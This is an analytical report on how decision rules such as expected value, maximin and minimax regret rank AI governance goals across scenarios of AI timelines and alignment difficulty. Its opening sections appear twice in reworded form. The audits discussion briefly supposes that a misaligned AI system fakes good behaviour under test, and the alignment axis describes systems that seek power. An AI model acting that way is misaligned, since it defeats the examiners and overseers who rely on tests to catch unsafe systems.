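# Decision rules for calling an AI policy goal robust across scenarios

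## Scenario cells, policy goals and the scores that fill the table

AI governance is the effort to steer how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards, treaties and public spending. People who work on it have to choose between nearer-term aims, such as mandatory audits of AI developers or a legal limit on the size of AI systems, well before anyone knows how capable the technology will become or how soon. One response is scenario analysis, in which the analyst describes several possible futures and assesses how well each aim would do in each. The analyst then looks for an aim that does well across the set, which is usually called "robust".

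Most AI policy goals do well in some scenarios and badly in others, and whether such a goal counts as robust depends on how someone combines the good results with the bad ones. A decision rule is a procedure for combining each goal's results to rank the goals or choose one. Four common rules are expected value, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing, and they can pick four different winners from the same results. A claim that an AI policy goal is robust may therefore depend as much on the rule as on anything known about AI.

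A policy goal is a nearer-term aim of AI governance that an analyst compares with others. A scenario cell is one combination of values of the uncertain factors. A score is a number that measures how well a goal does in one cell, with higher scores being better. The score table has one row per goal and one column per cell.

### The factors and the cells they make

A timeline is the time until AI reaches some landmark, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from useful to far beyond human ability. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable system pursue the goals its developers intend.

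Analysts make each of these more exact in different ways. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, defines a discontinuous takeoff as one in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It treats alignment as a yes-or-no question of whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

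Each cell combines one value from each factor. If timelines can be short or long and alignment easy or hard, there are four cells: short/easy, short/hard, long/easy and long/hard. In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke combines three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with three levels of technical safety difficulty from the AI company Anthropic (optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic). This gives nine cells.

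Nine cells are few enough to think through one at a time. Katzke puts the limit for this kind of reasoning at around four to six factors, depending on how many values each can take, because the number of cells is found by multiplying together the number of values for each factor. Hua and Belfield, in a study of EU competition law that Katzke reviews, used four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors, which make 15,116,544 combinations.

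Neither group scored every combination. Hua and Belfield mostly took one factor at a time, which is manageable but misses how factors interact. As Convergence Analysis points out, a person might prefer later AGI to earlier AGI, and easy alignment to hard alignment, but still want AGI sooner if alignment turns out to be easy. A table can record that preference only if its cells fix both factors. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computational method to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers, so their scenarios are about as reliable as the experts were.

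CFG cut the list by hand. Its staff began with 25 factors, kept nine that they judged important and roughly independent, allowed each to be yes or no, and listed all 512 combinations. They then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. For example, they dropped an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot yet speed up AI research, because they doubted that either government would treat AI as so urgent without that ability. This pruning is sensible, but it is also a judgement about probability, because dropping a combination as implausible gives it a weight of zero.

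The example that follows leaves out takeoff speed because two factors are enough to make the decision rules disagree. Longer timelines also generally go with slower takeoff, so including takeoff speed as a third factor would add several cells that hardly anyone expects. This correlation only partly justifies the omission, because a fast takeoff could still follow a long wait.

### A map with a winner in every cell

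The best-known comparison of AI governance plans over such a grid is the heat map in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), which compares three broad strategies across timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an advantage, and those developers use that advantage to build protective AI systems and spread them widely. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. Under a Global Moratorium, states jointly slow or stop development above some level of capability, mainly to gain time.

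The timeline axis in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* covers the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker, from about three years to more than thirty. The alignment difficulty axis runs from very easy, where current techniques keep working all the way to superintelligence, to impossible, where any system built with today's general approach ends up seeking power no matter what anyone does.

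Cooperative Development does best where timelines are long and alignment is easy, because ordinary regulation has time to grow. On long enough timelines, it does best at every level of difficulty. Strategic Advantage does best on fairly short timelines with easy or moderately hard alignment, because racing has already made cooperation difficult and a dominant project could limit misuse by others. A Global Moratorium does best where alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, on the reasoning that it doesn't matter who builds the technology first if nobody can control it. It also does better on extremely short timelines, even when alignment is fairly easy, because misuse and conflict between states become more pressing when society has had no time to adapt.

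The map assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Its makers called the second assumption unrealistic but used it to isolate the effect of the two factors. Both assumptions are reasonable for a map meant to show how preferences shift as those factors change.

The map is hard to use for choosing a strategy when nobody knows which cell is the real one. A government may think AGI could be four or twenty-five years away, and may have heard some good researchers call alignment manageable and others call it hopeless. For that government, the map has several winners but no overall winner. Counting the cells each strategy wins doesn't settle the choice, because the count depends on how the map's makers divided the axes. Adding a column for fifty-year timelines would give Cooperative Development more wins without any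 change in the world. The map also leaves out each winner's margin and how that strategy does in the cells it loses. Because the map shows only winners, a strategy that came a close second in every cell would not appear on it.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by SammyDMartin and co-authors, makes something like an overall recommendation. It treats Cooperative Development as the default, assuming it can work, because that strategy carries the fewest risks of its own and because governments could switch from it to either of the others more easily than they could switch back from Strategic Advantage. Those may be good reasons, but they come from outside the grid. Deriving the recommendation from the cells would also require a score for every strategy in every cell, including the ones where it loses, and a rule for combining the scores.

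### Deep uncertainty and the meanings of "robust"

Analysts hesitate to use an obvious rule, putting a probability on each cell and taking the average, because of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research institute RAND, uses a wider definition that also covers cases where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of how the system works, or on how to value the outcomes. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of decision rules on water-management problems, uses nearly the same definition as RAND.

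The narrower definition suits a score table better because the other two kinds of disagreement already affect the scores. Analysts with different models of how audits work will write different numbers in the audits row, and so will analysts who agree on the effects but differ on how much a year's delay in a useful technology matters. A decision rule takes the scores as given, so it can only deal with uncertainty about which column describes the true scenario.

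AI seems a fair case of deep uncertainty. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI regulation this way and adds that regulators persistently lack information. Katzke's post for Convergence Analysis has more direct evidence. In a forecasting tournament, generalist forecasters with strong records and specialists in the field argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI, with incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates did not converge. In a large survey of AI researchers, answers changed with the wording of the question. The evidence on how well forecasters do with AI questions is more mixed. One analysis of a 2019 tournament found that the forecasting site Metaculus narrowly beat chance, while another, of different questions, judged its record on AI to be better than that. I read this as good evidence that people disagree about the probabilities,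 which is enough to meet the definition of deep uncertainty, but as weaker evidence that no probability is worth writing down.

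## Scenario cells, policy goals and the scores that fill the table

AI governance is the effort to steer how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards, treaties and public spending. People who work on it must choose between nearer-term aims, such as mandatory audits of AI developers or a legal limit on the computing power used for an AI system, well before anyone knows how capable the technology will become or how soon. One response is scenario analysis, in which the analyst describes several possible futures, asks how well each aim would do in each of them, and looks for an aim that does well across the set. Analysts usually call such an aim "robust".

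Most AI policy goals do well in some futures and badly in others, so whether one counts as robust depends on how someone combines its good and bad results. A decision rule is a procedure for turning each goal's row of results into a ranking or a choice. Four common rules are expected value, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing, and each can lead to a different choice from the same results. A claim that an AI policy goal is robust may therefore depend as much on the rule as on anything known about AI.

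A policy goal is a nearer-term aim of AI governance that an analyst compares with others. A scenario cell is one combination of values of the uncertain factors. A score is a number that measures how well a goal does in one cell, and higher is better. The score table has one row per goal and one column per cell.

### The factors and the cells they make

Timelines refer to how long AI takes to reach some landmark, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from useful to far beyond human ability. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable system pursue the goals its developers intend.

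Analysts define takeoff and alignment more precisely in different ways. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, defines a discontinuous takeoff as one in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It treats alignment as a yes-or-no question of whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

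Each cell combines one value from each factor. If timelines can be short or long and alignment easy or hard, there are four cells: short/easy, short/hard, long/easy and long/hard. Corin Katzke, in a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, builds a grid of nine cells from three timelines and three levels of difficulty for technical safety. The timelines come from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5), and the difficulty levels come from the AI company Anthropic (optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic).

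Nine cells are few enough to think through one at a time. The number of cells is the product of the number of values each factor can take, so Katzke puts the limit for this kind of reasoning at around four to six factors, depending on how many values each has. In a study of EU competition law that Katzke reviews, Hua and Belfield used four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors, which make 15,116,544 combinations.

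Neither group scored every combination. Hua and Belfield mostly took one factor at a time, which is manageable but misses how factors interact. The post for Convergence Analysis gives the example of a person who prefers later AGI to earlier AGI, and easy alignment to hard alignment, but might still want AGI sooner if alignment turns out to be easy. Only a cell that fixes both factors can represent that preference. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computational method to derive four scenarios from clusters in their answers, so the scenarios are about as reliable as the experts were.

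CFG's staff narrowed the list by hand, starting with 25 factors and keeping nine that they judged important and roughly independent. They treated each as a yes-or-no question and formed all 512 (2^9) combinations, then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. For example, they dropped an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot yet speed up AI research, since they doubted that AI would become such an urgent security matter without that ability. This pruning is sensible, but it is also a judgement about probability, because dropping a combination as implausible gives it a weight of zero.

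### A map with a winner in every cell

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) uses a heat map to compare three broad strategies across a grid of timelines and alignment difficulty. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules give an advantage to trustworthy developers, who use it to build protective AI systems and spread them widely. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies, in law or in effect, and races to a dominant position. Under a Global Moratorium, states jointly slow or stop development above some level of capability, mainly to buy time.

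The timeline axis in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* ranges from about three years to more than thirty until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. The alignment difficulty axis ranges from very easy, where current techniques keep working all the way to superintelligence, to impossible, where any system built with today's general approach ends up seeking power regardless of what anyone does to prevent it.

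Cooperative Development does best where timelines are long and alignment is easy, because ordinary regulation has time to grow. On long enough timelines, it does best at every level of alignment difficulty. Strategic Advantage does best on fairly short timelines with easy or moderately hard alignment, because racing has already made cooperation difficult there and a dominant project could limit misuse by others. A Global Moratorium does best where alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, on the reasoning that if nobody can control the technology, it doesn't matter who builds it first. It also does better on extremely short timelines, even when alignment is fairly easy, because misuse and conflict between states become more pressing when society has had no time to adapt.

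The map's makers assumed that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. They called the second assumption unrealistic but used it to isolate the effect of the two factors. That is reasonable for a map meant to show how preferences shift as the factors change.

A government choosing a strategy may not know which cell it is in. It may think AGI could be four years away or twenty-five, and have heard good researchers disagree about whether alignment is manageable or hopeless. For that government, the map shows several winners and no overall winner. Counting the cells each strategy wins doesn't settle the choice, because the count depends on how the map's makers divided the axes. An extra band for fifty-year timelines would give Cooperative Development more wins without any change in the world. The map also omits the margin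 of victory, how each winner performs in the cells it loses, and any strategy that comes a close second everywhere.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* more or less recommends Cooperative Development as the overall default, assuming it can work, because it carries the fewest risks of its own and governments could switch from it to either of the other strategies if they had to. Those may be good reasons, but they come from outside the grid. Deriving the recommendation from the cells would also require a score for every strategy in every cell, including those where another strategy does better, and a rule for combining the scores.

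### Deep uncertainty and the meanings of "robust"

Analysts hesitate to use the obvious rule of putting a probability on each cell and taking the average because of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research institute RAND, defines the term more broadly, to also include disagreement about which model of the system is right and how to value the outcomes. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), which compares decision rules on water-management problems, gives nearly the same definition as RAND.

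The narrower definition suits a score table better because the other two kinds of disagreement already affect the scores. Two analysts with different models of how audits work will write different numbers in the audits row, and so will two who agree on the effects but differ on how much a year's delay in a useful technology matters. A decision rule takes the scores as given, so it can only deal with uncertainty about which scenario is the true one.

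AI seems a fair case of deep uncertainty. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) classes AI regulation as one and adds that regulators are persistently short of information. Katzke's post for Convergence Analysis has more direct evidence. In a forecasting tournament, generalist forecasters with strong records and specialists in the field argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI, and their estimates did not converge even though they had incentives to persuade each other. A large survey of AI researchers found that answers changed with the wording of the question. These results are good evidence that people disagree about the probabilities, which is all the definition requires, but weaker evidence that no probability is worth writing down.

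*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two problems with planning on a single forecast. The parties may fail to agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they may trust the assumptions too much and have the plan fail when the future turns out differently. The paper proposes Robust Decision Making instead, which tests candidate plans against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where they fail.

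"Robust" can mean several things when interpreting the results of such a test. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, it concerns whether policies and institutions keep working when the assumptions behind them fail. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) models how much pollution to add to a lake that might tip into a lasting bad state. It uses three definitions: giving up some of the best achievable performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, performing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. McPhail and colleagues ask whether robustness means insensitivity, small regret or avoiding very bad outcomes, and conclude that different measures capture different aspects of it.

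A goal with the same mediocre result in every cell is completely insensitive to the scenario, but in a favourable cell it may fall far short of what another goal would have achieved. Each decision rule makes a different meaning of "robust" exact. Under maximin, a robust goal is one whose worst cell is least bad; under minimax regret, one that never falls far behind the best available goal; under satisficing, one that is good enough in many cells. McPhail and colleagues also count expected value as a robustness measure, although many people use scenario analysis to avoid relying on it. None of the four rules measures whether a goal keeps options open, because a table with one score per cell can't represent a later change of course.

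### The running table

The example has four policy goals. Audits of developers are tests of AI companies' systems and safety practices, carried out by outside examiners under a law. The cap is a legal limit on the computing power used in any single training run, the process in which an AI model learns from data. Public alignment research is government-funded work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Security of model weights means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model from theft, since a thief with enough hardware needs only those numbers to run it.

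| Policy goal | Short/easy | Short/hard | Long/easy | Long/hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of developers | 60 | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| Cap on large training runs | 20 | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| Public alignment research | 40 | 5 | 80 | 95 |
| Security of model weights | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are invented to make the four rules disagree and are not estimates. Still, a reasonable person could defend the pattern in each row.

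Audits score well where the tests work. If alignment is easy, examiners can use existing methods to catch careless developers, and a law can build on reporting requirements. The score falls to 10 in short/hard because a misaligned system may fake good behaviour under test. According to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, conventional regulation may then not be enough, and a short timeline leaves little chance to invent better tests. In long/hard there is time to develop them, so the score is 55.

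The cap's scores follow nearly the opposite pattern. It scores 60 and 65 where alignment is hard, because delay is very valuable there, and does poorly where alignment is easy, because it holds back technology that would have been safe and useful. Its lowest score, 20, is in short/easy, on the assumption that the lost benefits would have arrived soon. This is the most disputable entry in the table. According to the heat map, slowing down helps on short timelines even when alignment is easy, because of misuse, and anyone who agrees would give this entry a higher score.

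Research takes years to produce results. On a short timeline, it scores 40 if the problem is easy, because it can refine methods that already work, but only 5 if the problem is hard, because it cannot solve the problem before the systems arrive. On a long timeline, it scores higher than any other goal, and its highest score is in long/hard, where the problem is serious and there is time to work on it.

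The security score is nearly the same in all four cells. CFG gives two reasons for worrying about theft, and both apply in every cell: leaked weights can put powerful models into anyone's hands, and a rival country can catch up quickly by stealing. But preventing theft doesn't help with a system that its own developer cannot control, so the score never exceeds 40 and is slightly lower in short/hard.

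No goal beats another in all four cells, so no goal is easy to eliminate. Security does not rank first in any cell, so a map showing only the top goal in each cell would omit it.

The table omits takeoff speed, partly because four cells are enough to make the rules disagree. Another reason is that *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* treats timelines and takeoff speed as correlated, with longer timelines generally implying slower takeoff. This only partly justifies the omission, because a fast takeoff could still follow a long timeline.

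### What a score measures

Each score in the running table measures how much better the world goes if governments achieve the goal than if they don't, not how well the world goes overall. Research can therefore score 95 in long/hard and only 80 in long/easy, even though a world with a hard alignment problem is presumably worse to live in. Ten points must also represent the same amount of improvement in every cell for it to make sense to add or compare scores across a row.

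The choice of what the scores measure can change which goal a rule selects. Suppose the scores measured how well the world goes, and easy alignment added 20 points whatever anyone does. Every entry in the two easy columns would then rise by 20. The cap's lowest score would rise from 20 to 40, above security's 35, so maximin would select the cap. With a threshold of 50, the audits, the cap and research would tie, each passing in three cells. Expected value and minimax regret would still select the same goals as before, because both depend only on the differences between goals within a cell, and adding the same amount to all four goals doesn't change those differences.

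Analysts can also score a goal as if governments will achieve it, or discount the score for the chance that they won't. The heat map uses the first approach and treats all three strategies as feasible, although its makers ranked Cooperative Development as the easiest to get adopted and a Global Moratorium as the hardest. The running table uses the same approach. If the cap instead has an even chance of adoption, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and the other goals' scores stay the same, the cap's row halves to 10, 30, 17.5 and 32.5, and the minimax regret choice changes from the cap to research. This adjustment is crude, because a failed attempt might do harm and the chance of success probably differs between cells. A frightening accident, for example, could make governments far more willing to agree to a cap.

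The rest of this report also assumes that pursuing a goal does not change how likely each cell is. This is clearly false in some cases. A cap on training runs is partly an attempt to lengthen timelines, and successful alignment research could move the world from a hard cell to an easier one. Katzke notes in the Convergence Analysis post that "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another". The assumption is safest for actors with little influence over the whole field, such as a small country or a single charity, and least safe for the governments and companies that largely set the pace.

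With the table fixed, the four rules give four answers:

- Expected value multiplies each score by the probability of its cell and adds up the results; with equal weights on the four cells, public alignment research wins with 55.
- Maximin takes the goal whose lowest score is highest, which is security of model weights, at 35.
- Minimax regret takes the goal whose largest shortfall from the best score in a cell is smallest, which is the cap on large training runs, at 45.
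- Satisficing, with a threshold of 50, takes the goal that reaches the threshold in the most cells, which is audits of developers, with three out of four.

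## Weighting cells by probability and choosing the highest expected value

If p stands for a cell's probability and v for a goal's score there, the goal's expected value in the running table is

p(short/easy) × v(short/easy) + p(short/hard) × v(short/hard) + p(long/easy) × v(long/easy) + p(long/hard) × v(long/hard).

The four probabilities must add up to 1.

With a probability of 25% on every cell, research has the highest expected value, 0.25 × (40 + 5 + 80 + 95) = 55. Audits get 47.5, the cap 45 and security 38.75. Research ranks first despite having the lowest score in the table, 5 in short/hard, because high scores in some cells make up for low scores in others when calculating expected value.

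Few people would think the four cells are exactly equally likely. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 70% to short timelines and 50% to hard alignment, and treats the two as independent. Each short cell then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% and each long cell 15%, and the cap now has the highest expected value. If she lowers the probability of hard alignment to 20%, audits have the highest expected value by a wide margin and the cap has the lowest.

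| Probabilities | Audits | Cap | Research | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% short, 50% hard | 47.5 | 45 | 55 | 38.75 |
| 70% short, 50% hard | 42.5 | 43 | 42 | 38.25 |
| 70% short, 20% hard | 53.9 | 31.9 | 48 | 39.3 |

The cap barely wins the middle row. If audits scored 62 instead of 60 in short/easy, their expected value would be 43.2 and they would win. Nobody can score a policy goal that finely, so the three options are effectively tied at these probabilities. The other two rows have clear winners, and modest errors in the scores would not change them.

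Security loses in all three rows, and no other probabilities would make it win. Tossing a fair coin to choose between audits and the cap would give an average score of 40 in short/easy, 35 in short/hard, 50 in long/easy and 60 in long/hard, which is at least as high as security's score in every cell. So for any probabilities, either audits or the cap must have an expected value at least as high as security's. Security can at best tie, and only if timelines are certain to be short. Someone who still prefers security probably cares more about avoiding low scores than the table reflects, and would have to change the scores to show it.

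### The probability at which the winner changes

An analyst can calculate the probability at which the option with the highest expected value changes, instead of settling on one estimate. If the probability of hard alignment stays at 50% and the probability of short timelines is s, research averages 22.5 across the two short-timeline cells and 87.5 across the two long-timeline cells. Its expected value is therefore 22.5s + 87.5(1 − s), or 87.5 − 65s. The same calculation gives 50 − 10s for the cap. The two are equal when 37.5 = 55s, so the break-even probability is 15/22, or about 68%.

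Research has the highest expected value below 68%, and the cap does above it. Audits never rank first when the probability of hard alignment is 50%, but they come close at the point where the other two are equal, with 42.95 against 43.18.

If the probability of short timelines is fixed at 70%, audits have the highest expected value until the probability of hard alignment reaches 37/75, about 49%. Above that, the cap has the highest expected value. Research never ranks first with short timelines at 70%.

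People can use a break-even probability without agreeing on a forecast. If the probability of hard alignment is 50%, someone who puts short timelines at 20% and someone who puts them at 60% should both choose research, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If their estimates were 60% and 75%, the break-even probability would lie between them, so the disagreement would matter and better forecasts might be worth paying for.

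*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. The study mapped which policy did better at different probabilities of high damages from climate change and of an economy that breaks the classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. The method seems to me most useful in cases like this, where analysts only have to judge whether a probability is moderate or large, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

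### Why each cell needs its own probability

The 70% and 50% example multiplied two separate forecasts. That works only if the factors are independent, meaning that learning how one turned out would not change the probability of the other. Otherwise the analyst needs the joint probability of each combination.

Take a forecaster who puts short timelines at 60% and hard alignment at 50%. If the factors are independent, research wins with 48.5, ahead of audits with 45 and the cap with 44. Now suppose she thinks hard alignment has a two-in-three chance if timelines are short and only a one-in-four chance if they are long. The overall probability of hard alignment is still 50%, but the cells change:

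| | Short/easy | Short/hard | Long/easy | Long/hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Correlated | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |

With the correlated probabilities, the cap has the highest expected value, at 45, and research falls to 43.5. Research falls because long/hard, where it scores 95, is now less likely, and short/hard, where it scores 5, is more likely. The headline forecasts of 60% and 50% are therefore not enough to determine which goal should win.

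The correlation between short AI timelines and an unsolved alignment problem could run in either direction. Short timelines leave researchers less time to find alignment methods that work, so the problem seems more likely to be unsolved if AGI arrives soon. But AGI that arrives soon will probably come from something like present AI methods, which researchers understand better than they would a design nobody has invented yet.

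To fill in the cells, the analyst can ask for the probability of short timelines and then for the probability of hard alignment under each timeline. The last two are conditional forecasts, and less is known about how well people or machines make them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, where AI forecasters have since caught up with the best humans. People at the institute expected conditional forecasts to improve gradually.

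### Equal weights depend on how the grid is cut

Equal weights seem neutral when nobody knows which cell is more likely. The usual defence is the principle of insufficient reason, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this principle, if nothing is known about the likelihood of K mutually exclusive events, each gets a probability of 1/K (*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*).

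The problem is that the analyst chooses K. Suppose a colleague thinks takeoff speed matters when timelines are short, and splits each short-timeline cell into slow, medium and fast takeoff. The scores stay the same, so short/easy and short/hard each become three columns with identical scores. Six of the table's eight columns now have short timelines. Equal weighting gives each column 12.5%, so the weight on short timelines rises from 50% to 75%.

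That exceeds the break-even probability of 68%. The expected value of research falls from 55 to 38.75, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Audits get 41.25, and the cap has the highest expected value at 42.5. Splitting the long cells instead would have helped research, so an analyst with a favourite goal could get the result she wanted by choosing which cells to split.

Asking experts for probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's stated probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever list of events they are given, an effect called partition dependence. They attribute this to people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little for what they believe. The bias appeared in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among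 people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

The adjustment doesn't have to fall very short to change the result. An expert might believe short timelines have a 50% chance but answer using the eight-column table. If she starts from 75% and moves only a quarter of the way towards 50%, she ends at 68.75%. The cap then wins by a fraction of a point, although under her actual beliefs research should win by 7.5 points over audits.

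The wording of a single question can have a similar effect. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated a well-known 2003 set of experiments on such questions with 603 Americans online. They found the effect in most of the judgement tasks, though it was weaker than in the original. They did not find consistent support for it in one of the judgement scenarios or in the study where people chose between options with possible real rewards. The evidence that the list of possibilities shapes the probabilities people state is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it shapes their choices is weaker. A shift in stated probabilities is enough to distort expected values, since those probabilities go straight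 into the formula.

Letting experts give a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias either, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops a model of these judgements to help correct the bias. A simpler precaution is to give different experts grids that are divided differently and check whether their total probabilities for short timelines agree. If they don't, the gap gives some idea of how much the grid affects the answers.

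### The argument over a moratorium

A commenter on *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* objected to the strategies its heat map rated best. He argued that Cooperative Development is the right choice only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy. He thought even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misaligned AI would be so much worse than delay, unless the moratorium had a reasonable chance of permanently preventing safe AI.

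Sammy Martin, one of the post's three authors, agreed with much of this. He said the map shows the best strategy given certainty about timelines and alignment difficulty. A model with full probability distributions, he said, would probably favour a moratorium more heavily, especially if short timelines or hard alignment had significant probability.

But he thought delay was not the only drawback. A country might try for a moratorium, lose its lead, and then face a misaligned system built by someone else that it could otherwise have developed a defence against. He thought this would be just as bad as the disaster the moratorium was meant to prevent. He also called a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds if alignment is feasible.

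In the running table, with a 70% chance of short timelines, the cap has a higher expected value than audits once hard alignment is about 49% likely. The reader's objection implies that the cap's score of 60 in short/hard is far too low. If that score were 600 and everything else stayed the same, the cap would win once hard alignment was about 8% likely, which is the modest chance the reader had in mind.

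If the cap has an even chance of failing in that cell, and a failed cap scores −400 there, the cell's expected value is the average of 600 and −400, which is 100, and the break-even probability goes back up to about 36%. These figures are invented, like the rest of the table. But better forecasts of alignment difficulty wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both men could accept the same probability of hard alignment and still disagree about the moratorium. They disagree about how often attempts fail and how much damage a failure does.

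### Where the weights could come from

Published forecasts are the obvious source for the probability of short timelines. They give very different dates, partly because they are forecasts of different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, published its newest estimates in November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they don't already include the effect of a cap and are a suitable starting point for judging one.

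The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system first becomes available.

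Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a single system that passes several tests. Manifold's question of the same name reproduces the criteria, which include a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to tell the system from a person. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the Metaculus estimate from March 2026.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some answers concerned a different event, the automation of every occupation. The results appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

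| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, from Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | General AI system | September 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
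| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same event | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

To turn these into weights, the analyst has to define "short", for example as before 2037. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, and an 80% chance that it does. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and a lower one before 2037. With a 50% chance that alignment is hard, research then has the highest expected value by a wide margin. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, which must put the chance before 2037 well above 68%, so on their forecast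 the cap has the highest expected value.

The Metaculus forecast falls between them. An estimate of September 2032 puts more than half the probability before 2037. But in October 2025, when the estimate was June 2033, the range given with it ran from October 2028 to June 2045. With a range that wide, the forecast could easily be above or below the break-even probability.

Some of this gap may not be real disagreement, because people mean different things by timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several meanings, including the arrival of a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Years could separate these events. The AI Impacts survey shows how much the choice of event and the wording can matter, since its two dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio,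 the survey's authors could not fully explain that difference.

Definitions don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, though. Doing all white-collar work better than top experts is, if anything, harder than beating 90% of professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project gives AI that can do it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of the institute's AGI by 2039. The cost limit and the panel's agreement could account for some of the delay, but it is hard to believe they account for all of it.

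An analyst therefore has to choose an event before choosing a forecaster. For the running table, the relevant date is when AI systems become dangerous if misaligned, because alignment research has to succeed before then. A superhuman AI researcher inside one company could be that dangerous, even if no one sells it at a reasonable price. This is a reason to prefer the AI Futures Project's definition for this table, even if the analyst doesn't trust its dates.

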